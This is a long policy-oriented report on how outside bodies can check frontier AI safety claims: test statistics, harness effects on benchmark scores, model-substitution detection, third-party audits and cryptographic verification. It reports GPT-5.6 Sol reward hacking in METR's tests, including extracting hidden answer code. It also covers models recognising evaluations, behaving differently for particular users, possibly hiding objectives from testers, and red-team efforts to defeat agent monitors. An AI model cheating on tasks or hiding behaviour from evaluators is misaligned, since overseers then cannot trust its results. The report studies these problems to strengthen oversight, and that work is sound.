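The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester wrote ten requests and reworded each 30 times, the filters may treat all the rewordings alike, and the test would provide little more information than ten trials. The upper bound for ten trials with no failures is about 26%.

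It also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the tester wants to draw conclusions about. The 1% bound applies only to requests like those in the test, so 300 short requests in English are weak evidence about long conversations in Russian. Attackers make this worse because they look for a different kind of request, one that gets past the filters, and then reuse it. A filter that misses one request in 10,000 on average can still fail nearly every time against someone who has found the right wording.

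### How the test setup changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise the conversation when it grew long.

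The reasoning effort set by the tester also mattered with the Standard harness, where Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, the score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting. The best result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

OpenAI had complained about this two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the older model GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game from scratch each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a similarly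 large effect.

Journalists then compared scores from different harnesses. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledges that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement.

The right harness depends on what the checking body wants to learn. To compare developers, it should use the same setup for all of them. To learn how dangerous a model could be, it should use the strongest setup a capable user could build. In both cases, the score means little without a record of the harness, the settings and the money spent.

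Scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

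| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An experienced outside tester therefore relied partly on the developer's own numbers. METR could also see the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary customers cannot, so a tester with ordinary access might have missed some of the cheating and reported a much higher figure.

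### Present or merely not found

In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's changes to the harness. Every recorded score was accurate, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the scores that these models could not play the game.

A single genuine success shows that a model has an ability, but failed tests can't prove that it lacks one. The model may have failed because the test software discarded its reasoning, the tester gave it too little time, a filter intervened or it deliberately underperformed. If it keeps failing more tests with better tools, it is more likely to lack the ability, but this still isn't proof. The 3/*n* rule doesn't solve the problem, because it only puts an upper bound on the model's success rate in the tester's own setup.

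Someone has to read the transcripts of apparent successes before reporting them, because a model can get the right answer without solving the task. For example, it may copy the answer from a hidden file. That shows some skill at finding hidden files, which may be worrying in itself, but it isn't the skill the task was meant to test.

If testers get a model to do something dangerous, they can simply report that "the model did this". If they fail, they should write "we could not get the model to do this with these tools, in this many attempts, at this cost" instead of "the model can't do this". A reader without technical training can then compare that effort with what a determined criminal or foreign government might spend.

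### When the model recognises the test or the tester

Some models detect that they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "I think you’re testing me" to evaluators, and that similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially in unusual scenarios. Anthropic said it still judged the model safe, but called the remarks an "urgent sign" that test scenarios had to become more realistic. A model may behave better in a test than it does with customers. Counting such remarks can't rule this out, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

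Models also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this effect with Transluce, a research organisation that examines AI models. They ran two Claude models in Claude Code, a programming tool that includes the user's email address in the text the model reads. They created 280 user profiles in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented ordinary Americans. For every profile, the model did the same four tasks, with the same set of about 100 items in each: predicting what it would do in ethical dilemmas, estimating its chance of solving hard questions, grading answers, and responding to borderline harmful requests. The right response never depended on the user's identity.

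Claude's average results differed little between well-known AI people and ordinary Americans. With the AI people, its stated confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower, its estimated chance of solving a hard question was 1.5 points lower, and the grades it gave answers were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Its rate of outright refusal hardly changed.

The model's behavior shifted much more for a few individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. It also treated her borderline requests with suspicion 7.3 points less often and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points and substantive help fell by 13. Zhong and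 colleagues found no sign that anyone had sought this treatment and consider it an accident of training.

They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell for 22 models, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Someone reading the models' reasoning would seldom have noticed the difference. In the main experiment, Claude mentioned a possible test in 1.5% of trials and recognised the user in 0.84%.

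The study probably makes the effect look more common than it is, because the researchers piloted more tasks and kept the four that showed an effect. They mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they answered set questions, which is only indirect evidence of how they would perform on a dangerous task. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the averages moved in similar directions, but different people produced the largest shifts.

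An official who tests a model from a government email address can't assume the results apply to customers. A checking body can open several accounts under ordinary identities, send the same test items from each, and compare the results with those from an account in its own name. It should also remove its name from folders and files the model can read. These precautions take little effort and make it harder for a developer to give the official tester special treatment.

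### The argument that outside tests cannot verify safety

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that test recognition is part of a deeper problem. They say AI laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and has only limited power to cause a catastrophe. Tests and simulated attacks record only what the model does while someone is testing it. A model that conceals a hidden objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

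How much outside testing can reveal depends on how well models can conceal things. If a model's hidden objective showed in 1% of trials, 300 trials would have about a 95% chance of detecting it, but no number of trials would detect an objective that never showed. Nobody knows where today's models fall between these two cases.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR considered this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that testers and OpenAI's own monitors would also notice worse tendencies. But METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could mean either that the developer had fixed the problem or that the model had become better at hiding it.

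The paper is less convincing on what governments demand. Seth and Sankarapu compiled 21 laws, policies and similar documents, but checked only four of them against the original text. One of these, California's SB 53, does not require proof that a model has no hidden objectives. They accept that a company can satisfy the letter of a law with its own paperwork. They argue more persuasively that readers then treat the paperwork as stronger evidence than it is.

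Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws state what a behavioural test can establish, and that testers also examine the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, simple classifiers trained on that activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This requires access to the model's weights, which an ordinary customer doesn't have. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to be conclusive.

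Many of the claims in a safety report do not concern hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability and to set limits on how robustly it behaves. Most safeguard claims are of these kinds. If a developer writes that its filters block practically every harmful request and a tester gets three out of 300 through, that result counts against the claim whatever the model's motives. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent without needing a theory of hidden objectives.

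A failed safeguard test is stronger evidence than a passed one. A model that recognises a test may refuse more often than usual and make its safeguards look better than they are. This behaviour would not produce a false failure, and a harmful answer that a tester has seen and checked is a real failure. A checking body that can pay for only a few tests should therefore use them to try to disprove specific, numerical claims about safeguards.

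### Checking that customers get the tested model

A tester who examined a model before its release also needs to know whether customers receive the same one. Developers can change the weights, the filters or the system prompt (instructions the developer adds to every conversation) without changing the model's name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

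Abraham and Bucknall checked whether nine AI companies offered a public way to confirm that the model behind an API is the one described in the developer's safety documents, and found that none did. Only Anthropic's safety evaluation named a fixed model version that customers could also request, and customers still had to take the company's word that the API was running that version. One person did the scoring, though the second author checked the evidence.

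OpenAI offers a partial solution called a system fingerprint, a code that comes with some API answers and is supposed to identify the setup that produced them. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request to six OpenAI model names 69,600 times over two months. They received between 37 and 223 different codes per name, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. This much variation makes the code useless for confirming that a model has stayed the same. A new code doesn't prove that the model changed either, because it may reflect different hardware or software.

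Statistical tests can do better by comparing the answers themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one pile of answers from a reference copy of the model and another from the service under test, using the same prompts and settings. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the piles is then

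*average similarity within pile A + average similarity within pile B − 2 × average similarity between A and B*

If the same model wrote both sets of answers, the distance between them should be close to zero. To see how large the distance can get by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates it after each shuffle. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test flags the service.

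The method typically caught altered models about 77% of the time, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues applied it in 2024 to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. It flagged 11 of them, for less than $1 per service.

A provider could try to hide a cheaper model by using it for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The test calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for differences in settings that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. With 200 requests and less than $0.16 in API charges, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. In one of the other three, it never detected the substitute, an older version of the same model.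 It falsely flagged one honest service in 6.9% of simulated audits. At that rate, a monthly check would wrongly accuse the provider about once every 14 months.

Methods like these need a trustworthy reference. *API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights, which are not public for most of the strongest models. *CertClaim* (2026) uses the developer's own service as the reference for closed models. That works for checking a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes how such comparisons exposed differences between official OpenAI models and versions that unofficial sellers offered under the same names. But the developer's service is not a useful reference if the checking body doubts the developer itself.

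To get around this, the tester can send a few dozen prompts ten or more times each during the pre-release test, save the answers as a reference and keep the prompts secret. After the release, it sends the same prompts with the same settings from an ordinary customer's account and compares the two sets of answers, as Gao and colleagues suggest for detecting changes over time. A programmer can automate this in a few days and repeat it every month.

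A mismatch is a reason to ask what changed and repeat the safety tests, but it doesn't prove deceit, since a new system prompt or an improved filter can also alter the answers. *CertClaim* reports that existing tests either wrongly flag honest providers after legitimate changes or miss models derived from the claimed one. A match isn't conclusive either. A developer that guessed the prompts could tune a new version to give the old answers. A change that affects only requests about biological weapons might also leave ordinary answers untouched, so some of the prompts should be close to the limits of what the filters allow. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, suggest using special hardware to prove a model's identity, but this requires the developer's cooperation.

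A checking body without engineers can at least watch for signs that a test result is out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) recommends a new audit whenever a provider announces that it will retire a model or redirect its users to another, or when the model's fingerprint code changes. A clerk can follow the announcements. Fingerprint changes would be a poor trigger for OpenAI's models, which had up to 223 codes in two months, because the testers would never finish.

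## Using third-party auditors with inside access

A third-party auditor is an organisation outside both the developer and the government. If the company or the law gives it access, it can examine what testing a model through its API can't reveal, such as discarded runs, alarms that staff dismissed and emails approving a release. It then publishes an opinion that a checking body without engineers can read. Such audits were still rare at the end of 2025, when Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and that few looked at how a company makes its safety decisions.

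### From contract to published opinion

An audit starts with a contract that sets its scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one model can miss risks elsewhere in the company. Besides its public model, a developer has research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions. An auditor who examines only the public model could truthfully report good safeguards and miss a riskier version that only employees use. A company with a well-protected API may also have poorly secured model weights, which a thief could steal and run without any filters.

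The contract also settles what the auditors may see. Black-box access covers only the model's answers, grey-box access adds part of its internal workings, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. Developers reasonably fear leaks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The contract may therefore let only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

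The auditors check the company's claims by rerunning a sample of its internal tests, attacking the model with its safeguards on and off, and reading release checklists and logs of problems that staff escalated. They also interview staff, because a signed approval form doesn't show whether the person who signed it had read the evidence.

Some audits test a developer's safeguards by trying to break them rather than by reviewing records. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities that a customer could not have looked for.

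The company reads a draft before publication. It should be able to correct factual errors and remove secrets, but some contracts also let it block the whole report. A favourable review is weak evidence if the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one. The auditor can reduce this problem by announcing the review when it starts, because people will then notice if no report appears.

The auditors' published opinion should cover what they examined, how confident they are, and what changes would make their conclusions outdated. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full text to the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, and a shorter or redacted version to the public.

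### The four assurance levels

The word "audit" can describe three weeks with an API or several years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such audits apart. They stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one model through an API, with filters on and off; a few internal documents and key staff | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model |
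| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | That the unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, logs, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
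| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | That no one has invented an unknown way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and large gaps between a company's policies and its documents. An AAL-2 auditor can also catch sloppy work, selectively reported results, and rules that staff ignore in practice. Neither is likely to catch a competent fraud. A company that trained a model in secret could pass both audits, because the company largely decides which systems the auditor knows about.

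Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". AAL-3 requires a complete account of a company's computing use, backed by cryptographic records of training, and AAL-4 requires hardware that can prove what it ran. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

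Audits at the lower levels are cheap by industry standards. AAL-2 audits of the ten or so companies that received the EU's safety questions would cost about $10 million in total at the paper's minimum estimate, roughly what Congress set aside for CAISI in 2024. The shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

An official should be wary of an AAL-1 label, the lowest on the scale. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. A company could advertise one as proof that it is safe, even though the auditor had spent a few weeks with a single product.

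### A review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

METR's review of the automated-research section of this report is a good example of a modest audit because METR described the process in detail. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, since the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show whether this was true, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

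According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, work began on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement. The supplement contained the survey questions, an account of follow-up conversations with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress. METR also had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions, both from an earlier review. METR and Anthropic discussed the material in a shared chat channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April.

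The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand. All 16 employees could have ticked that box while believing the risk was substantial.

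Five of the 16 at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied low risk. METR thought that this could bias the results, as could the heading above the key question, which referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", but it treated both as minor problems.

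Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, it disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic was expected to correct the passage, so METR prepared an updated review that omitted the objection, in addition to the original. Readers of the public report could not have caught this error. Finding it required access to the survey records but very little engineering.

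METR also disputed the argument's logic. Anthropic had tried to show that its model could not do all of a researcher's work. But if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously and bring the same dangers.

METR left several things unchecked. It saw summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could say only that it had no reason to suspect strong pressure on the employees. It lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before more dangerous fields. It did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence out of the public report. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

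METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. An official who read only the verdict would have missed the main finding, that the company had reached a correct conclusion on inadequate evidence. Months of safe public use also can't inform the decision to release a model. METR published the review on 8 May, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

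Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review and to veto its publication. It did neither, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was in progress. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

### What deeper access found

Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, received two METR reviews of very different depth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes read only the company's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight", and Anthropic again had a veto, which it did not use. Two weeks later METR published a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to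 Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An authority that recorded both simply as "independently reviewed" would lose the difference in depth, which is the most useful information about them.

The larger exercise revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. In the public report, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private report as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

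The public sentence was arguably correct, but it left out the most important doubt, which mattered because a doubling was close to the company's own warning threshold. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

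Even with inside access, METR was uncertain about its estimate that progress had roughly doubled, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Estimates from the benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the company's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive. Personal productivity differs from the pace of a whole company, but the size of the gap between that figure and METR's estimate suggests that METR was right to be wary of staff surveys.

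The public can't check METR's work either. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the findings harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one against giving it to a regulator in confidence.

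METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An authority with legal powers could use this table to decide what to request. The European Commission, for instance, could demand the redacted items from Anthropic if it needs them to assess compliance. Its lawyers wouldn't have to work out which of the company's thousands of files matter, because METR has already done so.

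### Judging the auditors

An authority without engineers can't tell whether 1.97 is the right number. It now has to judge METR instead of Anthropic, which is easier in some respects. An official can ask who chose and paid the auditor, what access it requested and didn't get, whether the company could veto the report, and what the auditor left unchecked. METR answers most of these questions in its reviews. But a careless auditor could answer them just as well, and the answers wouldn't show whether the auditor had chosen a sensible test.

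An auditor may also go easy on a developer for fear of losing access. Evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state assembly member quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Reformers have proposed several remedies, most of which exist in other industries.

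**Accreditation** means that an official body admits only qualified auditors and can expel bad ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities. This would keep out impostors, and a clerk can check whether an auditor is registered. It does much less to prevent leniency, as Gujarat's certified pollution auditors showed. An authority that lacks engineers may also end up asking the auditors to write the entrance requirements. If the requirements are strict, few organisations will pass, and those few will be hard to replace when they do poor work.

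Under **random assignment**, the developer doesn't choose its auditor, so a reputation for leniency no longer wins an auditor business. But this only works if several auditors can do the same job. Perhaps only two or three organisations can test a model's biological skills, and a rule against auditors that recently worked for the developer could exclude most of them. A practical version would choose the lead auditor at random and let it hire specialists. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies instead to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, which would make it harder for a company to rely on one lenient auditor.

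In **repeat checks**, a second team redoes part of the auditor's work. If the auditor has wrongly approved five of 50 claims, a second team that rechecks ten at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five. If the auditor was wrong about only one claim, the chance falls to 20%. Repeat checks are therefore better at exposing frequent careless approval than at finding a single crucial error. They work best on questions with a definite answer, such as whether the logs contain the test runs the company reported.

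The auditor must not know in advance which claims the second team will pick. The accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that its regulator planned to inspect, partly by hiring the regulator's former staff, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. Secrecy would be harder to keep in AI safety, where there are far fewer experts and they often know each other and change employers.

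A **common fund** would collect money from all developers and pay the auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, supports this because she fears a repeat of the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has also endorsed the idea. The sums would be small for developers, since a $1 million audit is 0.005% of a $20 billion turnover.

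However, auditors depend on developers for access as well as money. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from developers, though they give it free use of their models. It reported commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026, so it does not need developers' money, but it still needs their permission for inside access. A common fund would work much better alongside a law that guarantees access.

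An **overseer** would inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want one modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board's inspectors visit the largest accounting firms every year and read the working papers from some of their audits. They can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's rules and budget, and companies rather than taxpayers fund the board.

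Even this established profession makes many mistakes. The board's inspectors found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those they reviewed in 2024. The inspectors choose some audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. But AI auditors have hardly any of the detailed standards, professional exams and decades of practice that these accountants had, and there is no reason to expect them to do better without inspection.

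An overseer of AI auditors would need its own engineers, but it could serve every authority that lacks technical staff, so California, New York and Illinois would not each have to recruit a team. Until the field agrees on standards, the overseer could at least check whether auditors had done the work they described. Accreditation is the cheapest of the five remedies and on its own probably does the least. If an authority could afford only one remedy besides accreditation, repeat checks would be the best choice, because only they and an overseer test an auditor's findings.

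### Laws and promises in 2026

California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and transparency. He also ordered state agencies to implement both quickly. The register will help officials find an auditor and check its credentials, but it does not require developers to hire one.

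On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations that would change this, summarised in the Governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set minimum safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing and verification during a model's training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

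Illinois has gone further in one respect by passing SB 315, which requires annual audits of frontier developers starting in 2028. Until then, the state will have the developers' own reports, and auditors have about a year to improve enough to make the requirement worthwhile.

In a Connecticut experiment, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. A company they certify will find it easier to defend itself in court, but will not have full immunity. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. It had not become law by mid-November.

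The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in which the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, and a company could plausibly claim to have complied after hiring a lenient auditor for two weeks.

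Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more specific promise on 12 September. In an essay calling on the industry to slow down, he committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work continuously inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Because these evaluators would always be present, they could object before a release, which would solve the problem of late reviews like the one of Opus 4.6.

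The pledge had produced little by early November. Anthropic had publicly described the access it intended to give, but Jurkovic and colleagues had started work before that announcement and did not get such access. McCandlish said that METR's eleven-week assessment was also separate from the embedded-evaluator programme. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes work done inside both companies, but METR does not present anything on the list as a result of the pledge. To find out whether the companies have kept the pledge, an authority can ask for the evaluators' names, start dates and contracts.

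### Who should do the checking

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, wants governments to license private regulators. Under her proposal for "regulatory markets", the state sets the level of safety, and developers must buy oversight from a licensed firm responsible for achieving it. Dean Ball has argued for a related system, which he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. They argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than its developers do, and that fixed rules go out of date. Private firms can pay engineers properly and would compete to find better methods.

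This would suit an authority without engineers if it could judge the firms by their results. A government can count road deaths and withdraw the licence of a firm whose cars keep crashing, but it can't judge firms this way on disasters that have never happened. A good verifier and a useless one could both have spotless records for years, and developers might then prefer whichever is cheaper and less troublesome. California's November recommendations, on which Hadfield and other experts advised, would have the state set baseline standards. That would at least stop verifiers from competing by lowering them.

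*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, criticizes this conflict of interest. It describes SB 813 as a failed bill that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits, which may not match the version that Newsom signed. But the essay's main objection applies to any system in which developers choose and pay their verifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to hire good engineers and charge reckless developers more.

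Insurance would be easier for an authority without technical staff to oversee than the other designs, because officials would mainly have to check whether the insurer can pay. Financial regulators already know how to do this, and in New York, the department that will receive developers' reports already supervises insurers.

However, an insurer has no financial interest in preventing losses beyond its liability. If a policy covers $1 billion, a disaster that costs $100 billion is no worse for the insurer than one that costs $1 billion. Insurance for American nuclear plants has the same problem. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, an industry pool covers about $16 billion more, and Congress has limited the operators' liability beyond that. AI insurers would also have little claims history to use in setting prices. Some would evidently rather avoid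 the business, since Brundage and colleagues mention requests from insurers to exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses such as data breaches than to the catastrophes that worry AI legislators most.

There is a good case for having public bodies run the most dangerous tests. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon may require secret information that the state cannot give to a private firm, and the model's answers may themselves be dangerous. Stein and colleagues recommended that governments be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests for reasons like these. Brundage and colleagues generally favour private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments can supply all the expertise, but they too expect AAL-4 to need government involvement. A state without engineers could borrow them from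 an institute such as Britain's AISI and leave private auditors to inspect records and procedures.

Embedded evaluators may instead come to know the company too well. If they share an office and a canteen with a developer's staff, they may start to see its problems as the staff do. Banking supervisors have had this problem. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had missed the financial crisis coming. He interviewed its staff and found that supervisors deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One employee said they had seen this "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job.

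The danger may be greater in AI, where an evaluator could easily go on to work for the company they are evaluating. Rotating evaluators helps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this with the inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants, normally moving them after seven years at most. AI companies change quickly, so evaluators might need to move after a year or two and be barred from joining the developer for some time afterwards.

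Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sees a drawback in making such arrangements compulsory. Companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Anthropic's cooperation with METR supports his point, since its staff answered METR's questions willingly and disclosed the miscounted survey answer themselves. But a voluntary evaluator has to leave when the company asks, while an embedded evaluator with a legal right to stay, a separate employer and a direct line to the authority could challenge the company much more bluntly.

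## Technical proof that needs less trust

The authority has to take even an embedded evaluator's opinion on trust. For a few narrow facts, it can rely on mathematics or a chip's signature instead. It can confirm that a particular model got a particular score on a test, or wrote a particular answer, while the developer keeps the model secret. The two highest audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would depend on tools of this kind, most of which were still prototypes in late 2026.

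### Hashes, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one number in a model's weights produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. A developer can publish the hash of its weights without revealing them, and this commits it to that exact model, because any other file it later gives an investigator won't match the hash.

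A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory to stop the computer's owner from reading or changing what runs there. The processor also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement of which program the enclave loaded. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, with the processor vendor's public key.

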